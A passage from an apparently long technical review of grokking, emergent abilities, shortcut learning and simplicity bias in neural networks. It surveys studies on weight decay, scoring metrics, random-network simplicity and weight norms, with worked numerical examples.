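Suppose the right answer has strength 1 and the cosine of the angle between w and the right direction starts at 0.1. Raising the cosine to 0.9 takes about 300 time units if δ is −100 and about 3,000 if δ is −1,000. But the quick first phase removes only about 1% of the training loss, so the slow phase after it is a plateau in the training loss rather than grokking.

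The link to grokking comes from an experiment in which Kunin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. When they reduced the starting size of its embedding, the first layer, which holds less than 6% of the weights, the network grokked much sooner. According to their theory, this happens because a faster first layer speeds up feature learning in nonlinear networks. In a linear network like the one-neuron model, the same imbalance leads to kernel-like training, so the effect of δ depends on whether the network is linear.

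### What changes the features after the data are fitted

A network that gets every training example right may still have some training error. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, argue that weight decay maintains this error and that the error drives feature learning. They consider networks of the same kind as Lyu and colleagues, with a squared-error loss. Write Λ for the strength of a pattern in the kernel. While the kernel is fixed, the share of that pattern left unfitted is

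Lλ / (Λ + Lλ)

with λ measured relative to the scale of the loss. In the earlier example of a single weight that settles at 1.82 instead of 2, L and Λ are 1 and λ is 0.1, so 9% remains. In a two-layer network with λ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 2% of its error and one of strength 0.01 keeps 67%.

Under an extra assumption about how the error acts on the kernel, the remaining loss gradient strengthens the weak patterns that the task needs, over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). In this theory, that strengthening causes the late improvement. Very strong weight decay prevents generalisation because it keeps the patterns from growing strong enough.

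Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, with different learning rates (η) and weight decays (λ). Test accuracy rose sharply at times proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted. They acknowledge that models with fixed features, such as Kim's, show the same scaling, so this result does little to distinguish learned features from fixed ones. Their fit to the boundary between memorising and grokking is also weak evidence. It implies that the relevant pattern strengthens by only 0.03% before the network generalises, and it needs an adjustable factor of about 25 to match the timing.

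Their intervention is better evidence. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of another network already trained on the task. The networks with the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for those without it. Changing the kernel early made the networks generalise sooner, although the penalty may also have passed on other information about the task.

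*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) describes grokking in similar terms. It separates patterns in which training removes error from patterns in which the kernel is close to zero and error stays. The error that stays has no effect on test predictions. A network groks when useful signal moves from the second group to the first as its kernel changes. This division also covers double descent, but researchers have to compute it from the kernel over the whole training run. It describes what happened but doesn't identify what made the kernel change.

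Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show that a similar delay can arise without weight decay and without the discovery of any new feature. Their model has one core feature of small size c, which always gives the right label, and d nuisance features, which match the labels of the n training examples only by chance. It uses a single weight for each nuisance feature but a product of two weights for the core feature. It quickly fits most of the training labels with the nuisance features, while the core feature grows along an S-shaped curve. If d is smaller than n, the time scale of this growth is

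1 / (2c(1 − d/n))

With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and c = 0.01, this is 500 time units. If the core feature starts out supplying 0.1% of the right answer, the full formula gives about 4,250 units to reach 95% test accuracy. Weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens this to about 5,170 because it also shrinks the core feature's weights, and with weight decay of 0.001 the model never reaches 95%. In grokking experiments, weight decay usually has the opposite effect. So the direction of its effect, unlike the shape of the curve, can help distinguish the mechanisms.

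### Beyond grokking

This view also connects grokking to simplicity bias, if "simple" means well represented by the initial kernel, because a network learns such functions first. The rule of modular addition is short when written down but can be hard to express with the network's initial features, which would explain why the network memorises the table before it learns the rule. The late phase instead favours solutions that use few inputs or few underlying patterns.

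The connection to shortcuts is weaker. A shortcut works on ordinary test data, unlike the nuisance features of Gning and Dohmatob. It can also be strong in the initial kernel, and feature learning may strengthen it further because the shortcut predicts the training labels. The switch itself does not favour a core feature over a shortcut that fits the same examples, and a late preference for using few inputs could favour the shortcut.

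Emergent abilities are even harder to include because they depend on model size. Zhao treats abilities that appear with longer training separately from those that appear with scale. With common initializations, wider networks stay closer to kernel-like training, so under this theory, larger models should have longer delays. Davies and colleagues instead found shorter delays in larger models trained on modular division.

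## The case against a single mechanism

The theories described so far each explain one phenomenon, usually grokking or simplicity bias, much better than the others. Sceptics suspect this is because the four share no mechanism. In their view, grokking hardly occurs outside small experiments, and much of its resemblance to emergent abilities comes from how researchers score models. They also warn that a theory loose enough to fit all four phenomena may not predict any of them.

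### Grokking as an edge case

Jeffares and van der Schaar call grokking an "edge case", a phenomenon that challenges our intuitions but isn't prominent in practical deep learning. As evidence, they cite the inflated starting weights mentioned earlier and the fact that grokking usually becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. They make a similar point about double descent, which generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. A theory that unites grokking and double descent could therefore be correct and still explain little about the networks people use.

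Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit one phenomenon after the fact, from broad explanatory theories, which also make predictions elsewhere. Their theory about prime-valued weights is a deliberately absurd example of a narrow hypothesis. In an appendix, they explain why it seemed to work. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so small weights never round to a prime. In their grokking run, the weights started small and grew later in training, while test accuracy was rising. The count of primes was therefore an indirect measure of weight size, and it rose when the norm-hierarchy theory would lead us to expect a fall. They add that even an explanation based openly on weight size might offer little broader insight.

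They still want researchers to study grokking, because the experiments take little compute and can refute a broad theory or lead to something useful. For example, work on grokking revealed a numerical instability in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, and led to a more stable version.

Grokking's rarity is a stronger reason to give it low priority in research than to reject a shared mechanism. A rare case can reveal a common mechanism, as when a rare genetic disease shows what a gene does in everyone. If grokking and emergent abilities did share a cause, small grokking experiments would teach us about large language models, so grokking would be worth studying despite its rarity. But its rarity does matter for the absence test, because anyone who thinks the same mechanism operates in ordinary networks has to explain why those networks usually generalise without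 a delay.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Language models write their answers as tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a model's accuracy on single tokens can improve smoothly with size while its score on whole answers jumps. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability

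p^L

The next table applies this to an answer of 20 tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Cross-entropy loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the second, per-token accuracy rises by less than a fifth, but the chance of a perfect answer rises about 31-fold. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but assuming independence reproduces the shape of the published curves.

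It also suggests where a jump should come. Suppose the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, so that it equals (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of a perfect answer is then

exp(−L (N/c)^α)

which reaches 37% when the loss per token has fallen to 1/L. With α = −0.5, an answer four times as long needs a loss four times as low, and therefore a model 16 times as large. No new mechanism has to switch on at that size.

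Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, the share of perfect answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved smoothly.

Small test sets can make the jump look even sharper. At 0.70 accuracy per token, a model gets all 20 tokens right only 0.08% of the time, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

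They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those metrics. In a more direct test, LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

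Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Their explanation passes the intervention test because they could both produce and remove jumps by changing only the metric.

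A common reply to the metric argument is that some tasks really are all or nothing. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) illustrates the metric argument with an athlete who jumps a little higher each week but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. It adds that a long chain of reasoning requires many correct steps in a row, and that we often can't break a task into steps before we have solved it. We might therefore be unable to predict which new problems a model will solve, even with a perfect forecast of its loss. This is a good reason to care about emergent abilities, but it does not require any sudden change inside the network.

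### What the metric explains about grokking

In modular arithmetic the answer is a single token, so the formula p^L doesn't apply, but each example is still scored as either right or wrong. Suppose the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong answer's rises steadily from an average of −10 to +10 over 20,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 1 across test examples. Accuracy then rises from about 2% to 98% in only 4,000 of those steps, while the average margin goes from −2 to +2.

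The choice of horizontal axis can also make an improvement look sudden. Power and colleagues plotted training steps on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the later part of the run. On a linear scale, the improvement in their best-known run takes up most of the million steps.

Davies and colleagues plotted a single run on modular division in several ways. Its accuracy curve looks like typical grokking, but a plot of the logarithm of accuracy shows a small early rise and fall in test performance that looks almost flat on the ordinary accuracy plot. The rise and fall is more pronounced in the loss. The rise comes from the easy rule that zero divided by any nonzero number is zero. The network then does worse than chance on the other test examples, probably because it has seen each dividend and divisor paired with other answers during training.

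Changing the metric doesn't remove the delay in grokking. Training accuracy uses the same all-or-nothing scoring as test accuracy, yet it becomes nearly perfect thousands of steps earlier. So the metric can explain why grokking looks sudden, but not why it is delayed. Emergent abilities have no such delay by definition, and without the suddenness they show only that larger models do better. Suddenness is what makes the two phenomena look most alike, and a metric can produce it on its own.

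### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The metric argument does not seem to explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting that text, instead of by size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of their size or how much text they had seen.

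On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. If the loss depends on size as

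L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, a threshold η in the loss implies a threshold in size,

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

For example, if L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.5 and N₀ is one billion, a model needs four billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2.

Du and colleagues found the same turning point on the exam questions when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the right answer. They also challenge the use of the Brier score, where lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, though neither does better than guessing. The score can therefore fall smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 while the ability is still missing. By their estimate, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had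 rescored.

This is a strong reply to the claim that continuous metrics always remove the threshold, though Du and colleagues didn't test a continuous metric on the word problems. They found a bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump, and it gives only limited support to the case for a shared mechanism. They suggest a link to grokking, in which a model might already have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while still underfitting its training text as a whole, but they didn't measure whether this happens. Their results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that hard questions require knowledge a model acquires only at a low loss.

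Chance may also explain why some abilities seem to emerge suddenly with scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, which differed only in the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

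Suppose 10%, 40% and 70% of networks succeed at three increasing sizes, and successful networks score 90% while the others score zero. The average score rises steadily, from 9% to 36% to 63%. But someone who trains one network of each size will probably see a jump from zero to 90%, at a size that depends partly on luck. In the experiments, the most common result jumped at a particular size while the share of successful networks rose more gradually. The exception was a sudden change between two and three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as reflecting the minimum capacity needed for the task.

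They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored almost zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored at or above chance. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at or above chance.

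These results are evidence against the claims that continuous metrics remove every jump and that each ability has a fixed threshold in model size. They also show a difference from grokking. A grokking curve follows a single network, whereas a plot against model size connects separate networks and can jump because one happened to succeed where a smaller one failed.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows individual networks through training. In all five runs, several measures of the generated text changed at about the same time while the loss stayed smooth. For example, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The paper takes the agreement between the measures as evidence that the change is not an artifact of the metric. However, a string of letters either is a word or isn't, so measures based on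 counting words may share the same threshold.

### When a theory covers too much

Even if some jumps are real, they may not have a common cause. As the comparison at the start showed, the four phenomena differ in whether any training loss is left to reduce and whether they require a gap between training and test performance. A theory can cover all four by letting its central quantity behave differently in each case, but it may then be impossible to refute. For example, the weight norm falls during typical grokking and rises during stepwise learning. If a theory allows the norm to either rise or fall before a jump, measuring the norm can't provide evidence against it.

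Suppose a strict theory predicts that the norm falls before 90% of jumps, and a loose one predicts that falls and rises are equally likely. Because the strict theory makes rises unlikely, five falls in a row would favour it by about 19 to 1, whereas five rises would count against it by 3,125 to 1.

Jeffares and van der Schaar repeat a related warning from the philosopher Karl Popper against rescuing a theory with additions that have no testable consequences of their own. Truong and Truong's "clean norm separation" condition comes close to being such an addition, since researchers can check it only afterwards. The pattern-learning model of Davies and colleagues has a similar problem because it has many adjustable parameters. Their prediction that generalisation would also appear as networks get wider was riskier, and it came true. But wider networks often learn faster, so training for a fixed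 number of steps could produce the same result without any link to double descent.

Havlík argues that emergence is essentially the cooperation of many simple parts, and that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss this. No experiment can test this principle, so the sceptics' results don't refute it.

The argument has limits, because one mechanism can have opposite effects under different conditions. The best example so far is the feedback between layers that Nam and colleagues describe, which fits the opposite effects of smaller starting weights on stepwise learning and grokking. This is a testable link between two of the phenomena, though whether strong feedback and a lack of it count as one cause is partly a matter of definition.

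### What would persuade a sceptic

Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, but they would expect a real one to appear under every reasonable metric. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory adds other checks, such as separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for measures inside the network that change before the visible jump. Separating the questions matters because, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), opposite trends on easier and harder questions can cancel out and make overall performance look flat. The results from repeated runs are also a reason to train many networks of each size.

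These checks would establish that a jump is real. To show that it shares a cause with grokking, researchers would need the kind of evidence that Jeffares and van der Schaar ask for, a prediction that could fail outside the setting that inspired the theory. Researchers could estimate a theory's constants from grokking experiments and then publish a forecast before training any other networks. For the norm-hierarchy theory, they would forecast how much doubling the weight decay changes both the time at which a network leaves a shortcut and the size at which a language model gains an ability.

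Pretraining loss would be a useful control in such an experiment. If stronger weight decay changed the model size at which an ability appeared but not the loss at which it appeared, weight decay could simply be helping or hindering ordinary learning. If models with the same pretraining loss differed in the ability, something besides the loss would have to explain the difference, as it does in grokking. Du and colleagues can't settle this because they used the same optimiser throughout. They cite earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after further training on specific tasks, but the theory behind that work applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and most large language models are far from it.

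## Whether "simple" means the same thing in all four cases

Most theories of these phenomena involve a preference for simple solutions, but "simple" means very different things in different theories. People call a shortcut simple because networks learn it early. They call the general rule in a grokking experiment simple because it needs smaller weights than memorising does, even though the network learns it last. Anyone who links the two phenomena through simplicity therefore has to specify which kind.

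### Four meanings

Researchers use at least four meanings:

- **Learned first.** A function is simple if training reaches it early.
- **Small norm at the end of training.** A function is simple if a network can compute it with small weights.
- **Common among random networks.** A function is simple if many random settings of the weights happen to compute it.
- **Few effective units.** A function is simple if a narrow network can compute it, which is how Zhang and colleagues use the word in their theory of saddle points.

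Under the first meaning, networks learn simple functions first by definition, so simplicity can't explain the order in which they learn. To avoid this circularity, researchers need a measure of simplicity that they can take before training. The second meaning works only if we fix the size of the output because, as Lyu and colleagues noted, networks of the kind they studied can represent the same classifier at any norm.

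| Phenomenon | What people call simple | Usual meaning | Where another meaning disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | The general rule | Small norm | The network learns the rule last |
| Shortcut learning | The shortcut | Learned first | The shortcut may need larger weights, as Truong and Truong assume |
| Simplicity bias | The functions a network computes early in training | Learned first, or few units | A solution with a smaller norm may use more features |
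| Emergent abilities | The surface strategies of smaller models | Learned first, or few units | Surface strategies may need larger weights, as with shortcuts |

### What networks learn first

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. Their simplest feature separates the two classes with one cut. In a "five-slab" feature, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Either kind of feature alone was enough for perfect accuracy. To find out which one a trained network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples. In one experiment, the data had a single one-cut feature and 249 complex ones. Shuffling the one-cut feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 249 together made no difference. Networks did learn the complex features when the one-cut feature was missing from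 the data.

This behaviour is odd if "simple" means "small norm". Suppose 50 features each equal the label, which is +1 or −1, and a linear classifier has to output the label. Using one feature takes a weight of 1, so the norm is 1. Using all 50 takes weights of 0.02 each, so the norm is about 0.14. The features Shah and colleagues used are not all linear, so this calculation doesn't apply to them exactly. But Shah and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier combining all the features would have a much larger margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, than the trained networks had.

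Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer relies on a one-cut feature rather than a three-slab one, even when the one-cut feature has a much smaller margin. The proof covers only a bounded number of steps at the start of training, so it shows what the network learns first, but not what would happen under long training with weight decay.

In another test, they made the one-cut feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every seven-slab feature still allowed 100%. The networks scored 94–95% on new data, even after a search over training settings that included weight decay. Their training accuracy was 98–99.9%, above the one-cut feature's limit, so they had presumably memorised most of the remaining examples instead of learning a complex feature. Much like a network before it groks, these networks had fitted their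 training data although a better solution was available.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. One way around this is to rank the statistics of the data instead. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks first use differences between the class means (for images, the average image of each class). They then use covariances, which describe how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later statistics that involve three or more inputs.

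Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this idea with synthetic data that matched the real data in its low-order statistics and was otherwise as random as possible. Networks' loss on the synthetic data fell early in training and then rose. The researchers also edited images from one class to give them the low-order statistics of another, and networks early in training assigned the edited images to the other class. In text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and so on, and language models learn them in roughly that order.

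The same ranking suggests why memorising might come first in modular addition. In the full table modulo 97, each answer occurs exactly once with every first number and once with every second number, so the class means are identical. If a network trains on half of the table, the means differ, but only because of which sums happened to be chosen. A classifier that relied on these differences would do worse than chance on new sums, much as the networks of Davies and colleagues did on division. The rule appears only in how the two numbers vary together. By this measure it is more complex than the chance differences in the training set, even though a network needs a smaller weight norm to implement the rule than to memorise a large table. This argument is based on the structure of the table, and networks might memorise in some other way.

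Nam and colleagues suggest that networks may actually be biased toward frequent patterns. Simple patterns would then come first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common. Research on emergent abilities gives this some support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments on synthetic sequences in which transformers learned to pick up a task from examples in their input only if items in the data appeared in bursts and the data had a long tail of rare classes. If frequency determines what is learned first, a rarely needed ability could arrive late even if it is simple, as in the stepwise model of skills described earlier.

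### What random networks compute

The third meaning concerns networks with random weights, before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew random weights for a small ReLU network with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which function each draw produced. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If all were equally likely, a sample of ten billion draws would almost never contain the same function twice. But some functions came up repeatedly, and the researchers estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

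The common functions were ones whose list of 128 outputs is easy to compress. With K for this measure of complexity, the probability P of a function f satisfies approximately

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that training lands more or less at random among the weights that fit the data, and so usually finds a common function.

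This argument was hard to test while nobody could change the preference for simple functions without changing much else. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this by replacing ReLU neurons with tanh neurons. In tanh networks, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the preference. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with a spread of 8 did much worse than networks with a spread of 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

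A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to help, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20. In the networks with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this preference was too weak to help.

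By the same counting, a rule can be simple in this sense and still be less likely than memorising. Suppose the rule has probability 2^(−20), and 2⁴⁰ memorising functions also fit the training data, each with probability 2^(−60). The rule is then about a trillion times as likely as any one of these functions, but together they are exactly as likely as the rule, and if there were more of them, memorising would be more likely.

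Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the functions found by SGD would be from how common each level of complexity is among random networks and how well functions at that level can fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends closely. But they recorded each network's function when it first fitted all its training data, which is where grokking begins, and random sampling doesn't model change over time either. So how common a function is may explain which solution a network reaches first, but not why the network would leave that solution thousands of steps later.

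### How far the preference depends on the network

Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions untrained networks compute, using several measures, including how quickly the output varies with the input. ReLU networks computed simple functions at almost any depth and weight size. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine neurons, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, made the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, made them more complex.

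These results show that the second and third meanings differ. In a tanh network, smaller weights go with simpler functions, so a theory based on the norm and one based on random networks often make the same prediction. In a ReLU network, however, changing the size of the weights hardly changes which functions are common. If larger starting weights delay generalisation in a ReLU network, the cause must be something other than a change in which functions are common.

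Making networks wider didn't change the complexity of their functions. If the same holds for language models, a stronger built-in preference for simplicity is unlikely to explain why wider models gain abilities.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues then trained such networks on a task that resembles modular addition, in which the label depends on a sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the modulus, the faster the label alternates as the sum grows. The ReLU network solved only the modulo 10 version. On the other two, it fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other kinds of neuron solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies each neuron's input. Smaller moduli needed a larger constant.

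The same constant also affected shortcut learning. The training images showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks learned the colour more easily when the constant was small. They used the digit best at an intermediate value and less well above it. A stronger preference for complexity can therefore help or hurt, and Teney, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the preferred complexity has to match the target.

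In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an outer training loop to learn the activation function, which determines how a neuron responds to its input. The loop repeatedly trained a fresh network, tested it on held-out examples, and adjusted the function to improve the result. On addition modulo 27, networks with the learned function converged about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, and the grokking delay nearly disappeared.

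They ran the same procedure on a shortcut task that joins digits to photographs, similar to the one Shah and colleagues used. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function chosen to favour the photograph, the network relied on the photograph more.

This is one of the few interventions that affects both grokking and shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence for a common cause than it first appears. The outer loop produced a different activation function for each task, so the intervention was not the same in both cases. The loop also had access to extra information, which for the shortcut task was a set of held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label. For modular addition, it produced something like a sine wave. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a trained transformer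 consists of sines and cosines, so the new function may have helped mainly by supplying the parts of the solution.

Longer training also had opposite effects in shortcut learning and grokking. On the shortcut task, even networks with the learned activation function came to rely mainly on the simpler features after enough training. In grokking, longer training moves a network away from its first solution. A theory that attributes both to a late preference for simplicity would have to explain why networks end up with the shortcut in one case and the general rule in the other.

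### When the preference blocks the right answer

Two 2026 studies use yes-or-no functions to find out when a preference for simplicity does harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. A constant function has sensitivity 0, the majority of three bits has 1.5, and the parity of three bits has 3. Parity is therefore as complex as possible by this measure, although we can define it in one sentence.

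They trained transformers on inputs in which some bits had been flipped at random, kept the labels of the original inputs, and then tested the models on clean inputs. With this kind of noise, a wrong function can predict the training labels better than the true one. Suppose the label is "yes" only if three random bits are all 1, and each bit flips with a probability of 30%. When the noisy input has three 1s, the original had three 1s only 34% of the time, so "no" is still the better guess. Always answering "no" is right for 87.5% of the noisy examples, while the true rule is right for 83.6%.

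For parity, and for majority with an odd number of bits, the true function is also the best one for noisy inputs, and transformers often learned these functions from noisy data. When tested on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, they usually failed to learn the true function, though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. A preference for simplicity isn't needed to explain most of these failures, since any method that minimised the loss would tend to make the same mistake.

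Peters and colleagues constructed a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers converged on the less sensitive function. When they added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers learned the true function, though only for a narrow range of strengths of that term. The data stayed the same and only the preference changed, which is good evidence that the preference for low sensitivity had kept the transformers from learning the true function. The experiment doesn't show whether transformers favour low sensitivity because such functions are common among random networks or because training reaches them sooner.

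In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and plain fully connected networks on data with five shortcuts that agreed with the label 60% of the time and one core feature that always agreed. Each feature was the parity of about half the bits in its own block, and longer blocks made it harder to learn. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted the data but struggled to use the core feature once its block reached 10 bits, or 14 bits if the shortcuts had only two bits each. When every training step used new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse and in some cases learned almost nothing.

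Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, which also makes them better at ignoring noisy labels. But another result suggests that learning speed may be the cause. On a single parity feature with an 18-bit block, a transformer trained on 80,000 examples was still at chance after 10,000 steps, even on its training data. After 100,000 steps it reached 100% on both training and test data. Someone who had stopped at 10,000 steps might have concluded that the function was too complex for the network. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the other networks and used different learning rates and regularisation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of simplicity.

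The preference can help on the same kind of task. A 16-bit block has 65,536 possible inputs, and both kinds of network learned the parity perfectly from 8,000 of them, rather than learning one of the vast number of other functions that fit those examples. So parity is simple compared with memorising but complex compared with a weak two-bit feature.

### Simple solutions that are hard to reach

Miller and colleagues offer a way to reconcile early shortcuts with late rules. They consider models that minimise

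loss = error + complexity

and suggest that grokking occurs when solutions with low error and high complexity are easier to reach from the starting point than solutions with low error and low complexity. The model first finds a complex solution, and the complexity term then slowly moves it to a simple one. Here "simple" describes where training ends up, and how soon it gets there depends on where it starts.

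Miller and colleagues' linear regression experiment clearly shows the role of the starting point. Each input came with three misleading extra columns computed from it (its square, its cube and a fast sine wave), and the model trained on only two examples. To get a clear delay, they had to start with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful column and 0.9 on each of the others, and they saw no grokking without weight decay.

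Adding random bits to every input also lengthened the delay. In a small neural network trained on six arithmetic operations modulo 7, the delay grew roughly exponentially as the number of added bits rose from 10 to 40. The rule was no more complicated, but the network had to learn to ignore more of each input.

This explanation fits the order of events in grokking better than the idea that networks always learn simple things first. Its weakness is that "complexity" refers to a different quantity in each model. In the linear model it is a penalty on the weights, while in the Gaussian processes it comes from the statistical method that fits them. The explanation also needs a complexity term, so it doesn't directly cover the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest a hidden bias in gradient descent, but assuming one would help only if researchers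 could measure it independently.

### An experiment that would separate the meanings

"Simplicity bias" can only explain something if a theory specifies how to measure simplicity before training, for which network, and at what stage of training the preference for simplicity acts. If the theory doesn't specify the stage, the term can describe both a network that keeps its first solution and one that abandons it.

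Researchers could test this directly with small yes-or-no functions. For each function separately, they would measure how many steps a network needs to learn it, how much norm it needs at a fixed output size, how often random networks compute it, and how many units it requires. They would then pick pairs of functions for which these rankings disagree. Each training input would have two blocks of bits, one for each function, and both functions would always give the right label. On test data the functions would disagree, so the network's outputs would show which one it relies on. The researchers would test each network when it first fits its training data and again much later.

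If the order of learning determines which function a network uses, the network should rely on whichever function it learns faster and keep relying on it. If the weight norm determines this, the network should end up with the function that needs smaller weights, and reach it sooner with stronger weight decay. If the preference is inherited from random networks, it should persist in ReLU networks when the size of the starting weights changes, but weaken in tanh networks as those weights get larger. If the number of units matters most, the network should learn the function that needs fewer units, most clearly when the starting weights are small.

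## Whether weight size causes delayed generalisation

In most grokking experiments with weight decay, the weight norm falls before the network generalises. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that five networks of equal width but different design generalised at similar norms, with a spread of 14.5% around the average. They take this as evidence that the norm has to reach a threshold.

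The fall in weight norm could also be a consequence of learning. If a generalising circuit needs smaller weights than a memorising one, weight decay can shrink the weights further once the generalising circuit starts to take over. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared two networks of the same depth, trained on different amounts of data. Their norm curves largely overlapped, although they generalised very differently.

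To find out what the norm does, researchers have to set it themselves, which is hard to do without changing other things. In a two-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, for example, multiplying all the weights by 1.15 leaves every answer the same but multiplies the logits by 1.32, so the network becomes more confident. A training step of a given size also turns the weights through a smaller angle. An experiment on the norm should therefore start each network from the same weights and data, and control the size of the logits and the relative size of the steps.

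### Networks held at a fixed norm

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports the most direct test. Its first author, Truong, also co-wrote the norm-hierarchy theory. Truong and colleagues trained small networks without attention on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59. Without intervention, these networks grokked at a norm of about 55. A ten-fold change in learning rate hardly affected this value, but stronger weight decay lowered it, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to about 49 at λ = 3. The norm at grokking also rose with the modulus, so there is no universal critical norm.

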